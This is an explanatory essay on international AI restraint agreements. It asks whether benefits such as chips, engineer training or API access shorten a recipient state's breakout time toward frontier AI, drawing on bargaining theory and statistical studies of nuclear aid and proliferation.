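# AI agreement benefits that help the recipient build its own frontier AI

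## The bargain, the benefits on offer and the danger

Under a restraint agreement, a state agrees not to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), usually in exchange for something. That state is the recipient. The provider is the state or group of companies that provides the benefits, which could be chips, cheap access to AI systems, training for engineers, or money. In a simple version, a government promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models), and it lets inspectors into its data centres. In return, its hospitals, universities and ministries can use another country's best models at a price they can afford.

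Both sides have reasons to want such a bargain. The provider gets fewer rivals working on a technology it considers dangerous, and the recipient avoids an expensive race it would probably lose. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) argues that if the provider's promises are credible, a state may gain more from cutting its own AI investment and enjoying shared benefits than from a risky winner-takes-all contest. But some of the benefits that could be offered, such as chips and trained staff, are also needed to build frontier AI. If a state received these in return for restraint and later changed its mind, it would be closer to building a frontier model than if it had never signed.

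### Where negotiations stand

As of December 2026 no treaty of this kind exists, and the United Nations is still asking for talks. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A restraint agreement would need both, but neither would stop any state from building anything. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration from the same month, also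 sets no common limits.

The United States and China have got no further than talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). They planned to use it to share testing methods and open a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account includes no limit on frontier development. Washington was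 moving away from offering anything like a benefit on chips. In the same week as the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

No one has yet struck this bargain, though a fair amount has been written about it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both powers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an internationally coordinated halt on frontier AI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty articles.

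### Atoms for Peace and Chips for Peace

Proposals to reward states for restraint usually cite Atoms for Peace as a precedent. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers, and proposed an international agency to hold and distribute nuclear material. The United States then supplied reactors, fuel, equipment and information to research institutions around the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear work and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, made this bargain legally binding. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Under Article IV they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertook to facilitate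 the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Scholars still dispute how far this help moved some recipients towards a bomb.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) opens with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and applies its idea to AI. Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard. Second, they would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. Third, they would coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, using tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing. Benefit-sharing is meant to compensate states for the burden of the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

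This is looser than a strict restraint agreement, because members may keep developing frontier AI if they regulate it. O'Keefe also concedes that the comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is imperfect, since chips have far more harmless uses. He warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could be destabilising if a recipient could defect and "still walk away with shared assets" such as compute and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all that anyone with suitable hardware needs to run it). He wants benefits that empower recipients and are robust to their defection, but leaves open how to design them.

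The same tension appears in later proposals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer can conflict with non-proliferation.

### What a provider can offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into three classes, which follow the stages of the AI business. Development resources are the inputs: compute, technical talent, data, and information about training methods. Access to AI systems means letting people use finished models through an application, through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers), or by downloading the weights. Financial proceeds are a share of the money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

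For a restraint agreement, the distinction between capacity-building and use-only benefits matters more. A capacity-building benefit leaves the recipient better able to develop frontier AI by itself, even after supply stops. A use-only benefit helps the recipient while it lasts but adds little to that ability. To tell them apart, one can ask what the recipient would still have a year after the provider cut it off.

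| Class | Benefit | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips on its own soil | The chips | Capacity-building |
| Development resources | Cloud computing credits | Staff experience and any models it trained | Mixed |
| Development resources | Training of engineers, datasets, knowledge of training methods | Nearly all of it | Capacity-building |
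| Access to AI systems | Applications and API access | The work already done with them | Use-only |
| Access to AI systems | Downloadable model weights | A working copy of the model | Mixed |
| Financial proceeds | Cash, profit shares, company equity | Whatever it bought | Either |

Development resources are mostly capacity-building, almost by definition. Cloud credits are harder to classify, because the recipient never holds the hardware and the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw the credits as it likes. How much they build capacity also depends on the type of service. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that give customers direct virtual use of the hardware, which suit advanced users who want to develop new AI architectures, from services that come with ready-made tools for building applications. A team that spends two years using the first type learns much more about training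 large models than a team using the second.

Access to AI systems generally does less to help a recipient build its own frontier AI. It can also be very valuable to people who have none. At the start of 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues estimate was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Subsidies for subscriptions do little to teach anyone how to build a frontier model, although API access makes distillation possible, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Downloadable weights are riskier because the provider cannot take them back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a US-led alliance trains a frontier model, and users in partner states either reach it directly through an API or get it from a licensed local body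 that has received the model itself. Users might notice no difference between these two arrangements, but the difference would be very large in a breakout.

Cash fits neither heading. As Dennis and colleagues point out, it is more fungible than resources or access, and recipients may value it more for that reason. A government can spend it on vaccines, API subscriptions or chips. Earmarking helps less than it seems to, because money given for vaccines frees the health budget for something else. The effect of cash on capacity therefore depends on what the recipient can buy, which in turn depends on export controls and the chip market.

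### Breakout time

Breakout means leaving or violating a restraint agreement to build the forbidden capability. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and having that capability. Both terms come from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time usually means how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

The numbers in this example are invented. A state that has signed a restraint agreement has good software engineers but hardly any AI chips. If it decided to leave, it would need 10 months to buy or smuggle the chips, 5 months to build and power a data centre, and 9 months to train a frontier model and fix what went wrong. The steps run one after another, so breakout time is 24 months. If the provider had already given this state a data centre full of chips for medical research, the state could skip the 15 months of buying and building, and breakout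 time would fall to 9 months.

Whether 9 months is too short depends on how quickly the other parties can respond. Suppose they need 12 months to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. They had a year to spare before the gift, but after it the state would have its model 3 months before they could stop it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause of this kind between leading AI powers and uses the term "response window" for the time a country has to act on a secret advance. The window shrinks during the pause even when everybody complies, because the stock of compute keeps growing and a secret project would reach the frozen frontier sooner. Benefits that arrive in instalments should have a similar effect. If a provider ships chips every year, breakout time falls every year, and the estimate that negotiators relied on when they signed goes out of date. In the paper's model,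 cutting the lagging country's own research, or the flow of knowledge to it, lengthens the time it needs to catch up. A capacity-building benefit has roughly the opposite effect and shortens that time.

Figures exist for only some of the steps. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives about 4 months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. It uses these figures to consider how much notice a withdrawing state should give, and notes that 4 months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter, requiring in its draft 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after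 it leaves. Construction times don't apply to a recipient that already has the building and the chips. There is no settled estimate for the whole path. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as an open research question how long a state would need, from different starting points, to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

### Three questions about any benefit

The danger comes down to three questions:

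1. Does the benefit add capacity?
2. Does capacity make leaving more likely?
3. Does dependence on the supplier offset both?

How much a benefit helps a recipient build frontier AI depends on what the recipient lacks. Dennis and colleagues note that frontier development needs compute, talent, data and know-how together, so a large amount of one may be worth little without the others. Ten thousand chips shorten breakout time very little in a country where nobody can run a large training job. In the example above, the chips removed most of the delay because the engineers were already waiting for them. The effect also depends on what the recipient would have had anyway. If it could have bought the same chips on the open market, the agreement mainly changes who pays for them.

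A state that is able to leave the agreement may not want to. Dennis and colleagues report theoretical arguments that sharing benefits could make leaving either less or more attractive. Sharing benefits makes "losing" the AI race less harmful, so a state that is content with its share has less reason to race. But in some models of AI competition, sharing particular technologies narrows the gap and raises the laggard's chance of winning, which draws it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A state's choice depends largely on whether the rewards of staying grow as fast as the rewards of leaving, and a gift of chips directly raises the rewards of leaving.

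The recipient's dependence on the provider is the main thing that offsets this danger. If a country's hospitals and tax offices run on the provider's models, losing access would hurt, and O'Keefe's plan relies on that threat. But the threat works only while the recipient cannot replace what it would lose, and capacity-building benefits help it build a replacement. Once the state has its own frontier model, losing the provider's matters much less. The cut-off therefore has to do its damage during the breakout, and a short breakout leaves little time for that.

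### Why a provider might offer capacity anyway

A cautious provider would offer only API access, but recipients often most want capacity of their own. At the Bridgetown summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs), and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reports. In its call to action, the summit urged governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. Dennis and colleagues call the underlying motive technological self-determination and treat it as a reason for benefit-sharing separate from economic growth.

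Providers also compete with one another. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to face more "laissez-faire" offers of technological aid from China, and a state that can get a data centre from one power without conditions has little reason to accept conditional subscriptions from another. Providers have commercial motives too, since exporting hardware and cloud services wins their companies a larger share of growing markets.

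The recipient also has to trust the provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier AI states could renege on their commitments, and that a recipient that had planned around the benefits might end up more vulnerable than before. The provider can switch off API access in an afternoon, which makes it safe to give, but for the same reason a careful government would value it less and ask for something it can keep. O'Keefe thinks the likely recipients should lead in saying which benefits they would find attractive. If they do, they will probably put chips and training high on the list.

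## Formal models of bargains that shift power

A recipient that asks for chips and training may intend to keep a restraint agreement, but the provider has to consider whether it will still want to in ten years, when it has the data centres and engineers and could do better by leaving. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. They developed the theory for wars over territory and later for nuclear weapons programmes, and much of it also applies to a state deciding whether to build frontier AI.

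### Why a rising state's promise is worth little

War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments might still fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets.

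In Fearon's model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or starts a war whose winner takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and rises to p₂ next year, where it stays. From next year A will demand all that its new strength can extract, and it has no way to bind itself to ask for less. The most it can offer B now is the whole of this year's prize. B therefore attacks at once if

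δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of fighting, and δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a year from now. Suppose δ is 0.9 and c is one year's prize. If A's chance of winning is 40% this year, a rise to 46% next year is enough to make B attack.

B attacks because it expects a bad peace, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but he argues that such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He also notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of the sources of its new strength, because that makes an attack on it less likely. By the same reasoning, a recipient that chose API access over chips would make its own promise easier to believe.

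Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind this case and several others. Each side has some payoff that it can lock in by acting alone. In a restraint agreement, the recipient can lock in what breakout would bring, and the provider can lock in whatever it would secure through sanctions or force. Subtract both from the total value that a deal would divide, and the remainder is the bargaining surplus. A deal is sure to fail when

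δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are the lock-in payoffs of the rising and the declining side, t is the year, and B is the total. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one year, and the right-hand side is the surplus.

In a hypothetical example, a deal creates value of 10 a year, worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The recipient could secure 50 alone and the provider 20, so the surplus is 30. Next year the recipient will be able to secure 90, worth 81 today. Power therefore shifts by 31, which is more than the surplus. The provider can then expect at most 19 from the deal (all 10 of the first year's value, plus 9 for all later years), so it would rather take the 20 it could secure alone.

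The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the condition concerns the shift in a single period. In Powell's version of the war model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later year too. Very patient states then fight if the one-period shift in the chance of winning, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points for them to fight. The same shift spread over ten periods would not meet the condition. The bargain is therefore more likely to last if the provider delivers chips slowly than if it delivers them all at once.

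Powell adds a second way for a bargain to fail, even when power isn't shifting. Guarding the status quo costs money every year, and a state may decide that ending the threat would be cheaper. In 1953 Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A provider that has shipped chips faces a milder version of this problem. It must pay for inspectors, intelligence and the ability to respond quickly, and needs more of all three as the recipient's breakout time shrinks.

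### When the concession itself moves the balance

In the models above, power shifts for reasons outside the bargain, such as economic growth, but in a restraint agreement the provider may cause the shift by giving benefits. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem with territory. In each round, one state proposes a border, and the other accepts it or fights. The chance of winning a war depends on how much land each state held in the previous round, so every concession makes the next demand harder to refuse.

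Fearon proves that the state losing ground will not fight at the outset if neither state likes gambling for its own sake, land can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces, and a small gain in land never brings a sudden leap in military strength. In each round, the demanding state takes as much land as it can without making war worthwhile for the other.

States concede less per round when the concession strengthens the other side. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each slice has size c(1 − δ)², where c is again the conceding state's cost of war. If the land had no effect on power, the demanding state would take c(1 − δ) at once and then stop. With δ at 0.9 and c at 1, each slice is 0.01 and the single concession is 0.1, so it takes ten rounds to give away as much.

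The slicing eventually stops at a stable border if an extra 10% of the land raises the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. If it raises the chance by more, the state that starts ahead gradually absorbs nearly all of the other. AI inputs could lead to either outcome, depending on what else the recipient still lacks.

A bargain can fail if a concession would suddenly make the recipient much stronger. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river, where either state could conquer the other once it got across. If one state is unhappy enough with the border to fight, and any concession would put it across the river, the other prefers to fight now. In his 1995 article he cites Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there. A provider can ship chips a thousand at a time, but it can't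 divide model weights this way, because half a model is useless and one file transfer can take a recipient from nothing to a working system. Chips may also produce a sudden jump when the recipient's cluster becomes just big enough for a frontier training run.

In Fearon's model, a leap in power of any size can be enough to cause war if the states are patient, because the losses from war become trivial compared with an endless stream of future benefits. Powell reworks the model so that war destroys a fixed fraction d of all future benefits. When the conceding state sets the terms, only a leap of at least d/(1 − d) makes fighting certain, which is again 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the benefits. When the demanding state sets the terms, a leap of any size can still be enough to cause war. So a sole supplier of advanced chips has more room for error than one that has to outbid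 a rival power.

### An illustration: the yearly price of restraint

These numbers are also invented. If the recipient breaks out, it gains a lump sum K of 50 but receives no further benefits from the provider. As long as it stays in, the provider gives it a benefit x every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, x a year forever is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, today. The recipient stays if 10x is at least 50, so the provider must give it at least 5 a year. The provider is willing to give up to 10.

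If each unit of benefit adds one unit to capacity K, the first year's benefit of 5 raises K to 55, and the benefit required the next year is 5.5. The required benefit grows 10% a year and passes the provider's ceiling after 8 years. If each unit adds 0.2 to K, the required benefit grows 2% a year and passes the ceiling after 36 years. If the benefit adds nothing, the required benefit stays at 5.

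This recipient is short-sighted, because it judges each offer without noticing that the gift improves its own exit. A recipient that looks ahead knows that if it takes x this year, it can break out next year for K + x. It also knows that the provider will then offer just enough to match that sum. It therefore accepts when

x + 0.9(K + x) ≥ K

With K at 50, x only has to be about 2.63. The recipient accepts roughly half as much because it also values being better off if it exits.

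| Added to K by each unit of benefit | First-year price, short-sighted recipient | Passes 10 after | First-year price, recipient that looks ahead | Passes 10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | never | 5 | never |
| 0.2 | 5 | 36 years | 4.24 | 52 years |
| 1 | 5 | 8 years | 2.63 | 27 years |

Capacity-building benefits are thus cheaper inducements at first, but they raise the price later. In the bottom row, the price for the recipient that looks ahead grows by about 5.3% a year and after 13 years exceeds the price of a benefit that builds no capacity. When the provider gives up after 27 years, K has grown from 50 to about 200, and the recipient leaves with four times the breakout prize it had when it signed.

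The arrangement works much like a loan. If the provider kept paying forever, the present value of its payments would be 50 whichever benefit it chose, but with the capacity-building benefit, more of those payments would come later. A government that does not expect to be in office in 13 years may find that delay attractive.

The example assumes that capacity never loses value, but AI chips lose value over time. Suppose K lost 10% of its value each year as the frontier advanced. In the one-for-one case, a yearly gift of 5 would then exactly replace the recipient's loss, and the price would stay at 5 under either kind of reasoning. The problem arises when gifts add capacity faster than it becomes obsolete.

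### What dependence changes

In the model so far, a recipient that leaves the agreement loses only its future payments. If it has also come to depend on the provider's models, being cut off would do further damage D, so breaking out is worth only K − D. If D is 20, the payment needed to keep the recipient from breaking out falls from 5 to 3.

Dependence can grow with each payment, just as capacity can. Let each unit of benefit add a to K and b to D. A recipient that looks ahead now accepts

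x = 0.1(K − D) / (1 + 0.9(a − b))

If a is larger than b, the earlier result holds, but the price rises more slowly. The result reverses if b is larger than a, because each payment makes leaving less attractive. For example, a state that does not yet depend on the provider at all might be offered a subsidised model subscription with a at 0.2 and b at 0.5. The state will not accept less than 6.85 in the first year, because it foresees that its bargaining position will weaken. The price then falls by about 4% a year and is below 5 after 8 years.

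In this case the recipient has to worry about a broken promise. As the recipient becomes more dependent, the provider can give it less each year, and nothing in the model prevents this. The provider has to offer more at the start to secure agreement when the benefits create dependence, for the same reason that it can offer less when they are chips.

The total damage from a cut-off, D, also depends on how long the recipient takes to replace what it lost. Suppose the recipient loses 4 a year until it has a replacement. If it can never build one, D is 40, and with K at 50 the price of restraint is only 1 a year. If it can build one in two years, D is 7.6 and the price is 4.24 a year. Chips and training shorten that time, so they both raise K and reduce D. A provider that hands over a data centre therefore cannot count on a bundle of subscriptions to offset the effect. The country histories of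 nuclear aid address how much leverage suppliers have had in practice.

### Buying out a weapons programme

Models of nuclear bargaining come closer to a restraint agreement, because the rising state has to choose to build. Spaniel's model in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) showed that offering a state concessions for ending its nuclear programme can work. The result surprised him, as he had set out to prove that such deals must fail. When President Obama offered one to Iran, Spaniel had reasoned that strong states concede only to power, so a state without weapons would have nothing to bargain with.

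In Spaniel's model, two states bargain over an unlimited number of rounds, and building weapons costs money and shifts power. The rising state does not build, even without concessions, if it faces a credible threat of preventive war or if the weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions in line with what the programme is worth, and the rising state accepts. The deal lasts because the rising state would build if the concessions stopped.

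That reasoning takes the cost of building as fixed, but chips and training lower it. Suppose a frontier model would be worth 80 to a recipient but would cost 100 to build. The recipient needs no payment to refrain, since building would leave it 20 worse off. If a gift of chips cuts the cost to 60, breakout becomes worth 20, and with the discount factor used above, the provider must pay 2 a year to prevent a breakout that the recipient had no incentive to attempt before the gift.

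Spaniel's result for the middle range holds up better. Concessions still have to match the value of the programme, but that value now rises with each concession. If the concessions only lower the cost of building, the value stops rising once building is free. Breakout is then worth 80, and the required concession is 8 a year. A provider willing to concede 10 a year can keep the deal going indefinitely, though it concedes more than it expected to. If the frontier model were worth 120, the required concession would rise towards 12 a year, and the deal would collapse once it passed 10.

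The result about preventive war is the most fragile, because a gift that lets the recipient break out faster than the provider can respond removes the threat of war. The provider would also have no violation to react to while the chips were arriving, because it would be sending them itself.

In Bas and Coe's (2018) theory of nonproliferation deals, a deal is possible only if there would be costly conflict without one. Deals are most likely early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal relies on the threat of immediate conflict, yet it has to be more generous. A state that expects the generous late offer will turn down the early one and continue its programme. In Bas and Coe's earlier model (2016), a rival without a deal watches the programme as well as it can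 and attacks only when success seems imminent, but whether it notices in time depends on chance.

Capacity-building benefits would upset this pattern. A state that accepts an early deal and receives chips moves on to the middle stage, where deals are least likely, without breaking any rule. It also no longer has to refuse the early deal to reach the late one, because it can sign, comply, collect the chips and renegotiate from a stronger position. Early deals would then be easier to sign but harder to sustain, as in the worked example. Later deals would still have to be more generous, and the provider's own benefits would bring them forward. These conclusions are inferences, because in Bas and Coe's theory the state advances through its own programme. Testing them properly would require a model in which the payment also helps the state advance.

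### Sharing technology with a rival in a race

In a technology race a state may fear coming second more than it values any single benefit. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Their assumptions are as follows:

- Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Both states can see both levels.
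- In each period a state can wait, or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.
- A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.
- The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster costs each of them 1. The term e, which they call enmity, lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than share a disaster.

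A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or does not much mind losing. If it is hostile and close enough to have a real chance, it cuts corners on safety and gambles on the risky technology. If it catches up completely, the risk of disaster falls again because it no longer needs to gamble. A moderately hostile laggard, however, uses the risky technology only once it has caught up.

Knowledge arrives by chance in this model and nobody shares it, so the worry that Dennis and colleagues report, that sharing could draw a laggard into a race, can only be inferred from it. A simplified version of the payoffs supports that inference. Suppose that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability s and causes a disaster with probability r. Deploying now is the better choice if its enmity e is greater than r/(s + r). With r at 18% and s at 5%, enmity has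 to exceed 0.78. If shared technology raises s to 32% and leaves r unchanged, enmity only has to exceed 0.36. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would therefore wait without the shared technology and deploy with it.

Even sharing safety knowledge can make a disaster more likely. In one case that Stafford and colleagues compute, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states can hold off from deploying as long as the most powerful version available to them carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both always deploy it when the risk is below about 17%. A provider that shared methods for cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall danger, although large enough safety gains do reduce it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead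 greatly improves the odds of victory. A modest gift would also change the laggard's chances more in such a race.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, makes the best formal case for giving the recipient AI capacity. It models a bargain that closely resembles a restraint agreement. The laggard stops its own AI research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. Under the bargain, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

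In their model, cash cannot replace shared technology. A leader that made regular cash payments would pull further ahead each year until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word but also makes breakout more dangerous for the leader.

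When the prize for winning is large, the bargain may hold only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. Both sides cooperate when the gap is two discoveries, but the leader does not share when it is three or more.

This result depends on the leader continuing to make discoveries. If a restraint agreement also froze frontier development in the provider's own country, the provider would have no new discoveries to offset the ones it shared, and each transfer would narrow the gap. In the example, a single transfer would reduce the gap from two to one, and the laggard would start racing. A provider that keeps developing avoids this, but it has to share technology about as fast as it makes discoveries, and Stafford and Trager do not settle how to measure this. They suggest that the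 leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or release particular milestones on a schedule.

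## Statistical studies of nuclear aid and weapons programmes

Formal models can show how a capacity-building benefit might wreck a restraint agreement, but not how often it would. The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear aid. Of the dozens of states that have accepted it since the 1950s, most promised not to build a bomb, and a few built one. Political scientists have studied whether aid made weapons more likely, and their results conflict. They define aid differently, and reclassifying one or two states can change the result because so few have tried to build a bomb.

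### Counting cooperation agreements

A nuclear cooperation agreement is a treaty that lets one state supply another with civilian nuclear technology, material or knowledge. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that states receiving peaceful aid are more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially when they face security threats. He argues that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof" and that even training scientists adds to the risk.

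Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear aid can help a state build a bomb in two ways. First, nearly everything in a weapons programme also has a civilian use. For example, an enrichment plant, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Second, a civilian programme teaches people to handle radioactive material, make fuel and run reactors, and they can later apply those skills to a weapon.

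Aid can also make a state more willing to start a weapons programme. Scholars in the 1960s and 1970s called this "technological momentum". A state with no plan for a bomb gains skills and equipment one project at a time, until the remaining steps look short and tempting. Aid also creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which may push for a bomb to win money and prestige. The bargaining models include opportunity, since a gift can make breakout easier, but not this change in willingness, because they assume that a state's preferences stay the same.

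In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann tested both claims and reported the size of the effects. For every state with available data from 1950 to 2000, he kept a running total of the agreements that entitled it to aid. The total never falls, because a state keeps what it has learned. He then estimated the hazard of starting a weapons programme, which is the chance that a state would start one in a given year if it had not yet done so. In a second analysis, he did the same for acquiring a bomb.

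He controlled for income per head, heavy industry, long-running rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. Some versions added membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sensitive nuclear assistance, which is help with the steps closest to making a bomb. Scholars disagree about when some programmes began, so he ran the analysis on two lists of dates, one by Singh and Way and the other by Jo and Gartzke. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results in that order.

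| Change in a state's situation | Hazard of starting a programme | Hazard of acquiring a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| One more cooperation agreement | +11% / +12% | +12% / +8% |
| One more military dispute a year | +51% / +31% | +76% / +54% |
| Reaching the threshold for heavy industry | +325% / +236% | +16,200% / +7,500% |
| Having a long-running rival | +868% / +751% | +900% / +1,200% |

Each agreement has a small effect, but states sign many. The average country in Fuhrmann's data had about 15 by 2000. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when Singh and Way date the start of its weapons programme. Fuhrmann says the eight extra agreements raised its hazard of starting one by 88%, which is eight times 11%. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so the increase should be about 130%.

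The risk that a state starts a weapons programme may still be low after it has more than doubled. Singh and Way list 13 states that started programmes between 1950 and 2000, or roughly one start per 500 states each year. Eight more agreements would raise that rate to about one in 230. This is a small annual risk for a provider with one recipient, but it adds up over decades and across many recipients.

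The estimate is also imprecise. With Singh and Way's dates, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one more agreement runs from practically zero to an increase of about 24%. With the other list, it is about 1% to 23%. Without any controls, Fuhrmann's estimated effect on starting a programme is only 1.7% per agreement. This is probably because rich states sign the most agreements but seldom start weapons programmes, which hides any effect of aid until one compares states of similar wealth. Using controls is therefore sensible, but the result depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

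### Threats, training and treaty promises

Security threats matter when choosing recipients. In the 2009 article, Fuhrmann finds that aid and threats reinforce each other. Even if they did not, the same aid would add more risk in a threatened state, because it multiplies a higher starting risk. Suppose a state without a rival has a 0.1% chance of starting a programme in a given year. By the thesis estimates, a similar state with a rival has a chance of nearly 1%. Five more agreements would raise the first figure to about 0.17% and the second to about 1.65%, an increase roughly ten times as large.

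The evidence on training is more indirect. In the thesis, Fuhrmann finds that the number of agreements still has an effect after he controls for sensitive assistance, and he infers that innocuous aid matters. But he does not count training separately. An agreement to train ten physicists adds one to a state's total, and so does an agreement to supply a reactor. The thesis is therefore better evidence about innocuous aid as a whole than about training alone.

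Fuhrmann's results for the Non-Proliferation Treaty come close to a test of a restraint agreement. With Singh and Way's dates, signing the treaty is associated with a hazard of starting a weapons programme that is about 90% lower. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the estimated reduction is about 55% and could easily be due to chance. Neither figure isolates the effect of the promise itself, because states that don't want a bomb are also the most willing to sign. Fuhrmann notes that no state had acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the treaty. North Korea withdrew in 2003, before its first test in 2006.

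### Ordinary aid and sensitive aid

A provider that accepted Fuhrmann's conclusion would have to treat nearly every nuclear benefit as dangerous. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, attributes the danger to a much smaller class of transfers, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. This class covers help designing or building weapons, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). He finds that states that receive this assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

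Kroenig gives four reasons. The recipient can copy a working design, and it can save years of trial and error by learning from people with practical experience. It also spends less money. Finally, it may finish before anyone can stop it, because imported technology can bring a state close to a bomb before other governments understand what is happening. This last reason is the nuclear equivalent of a breakout time shorter than the response time.

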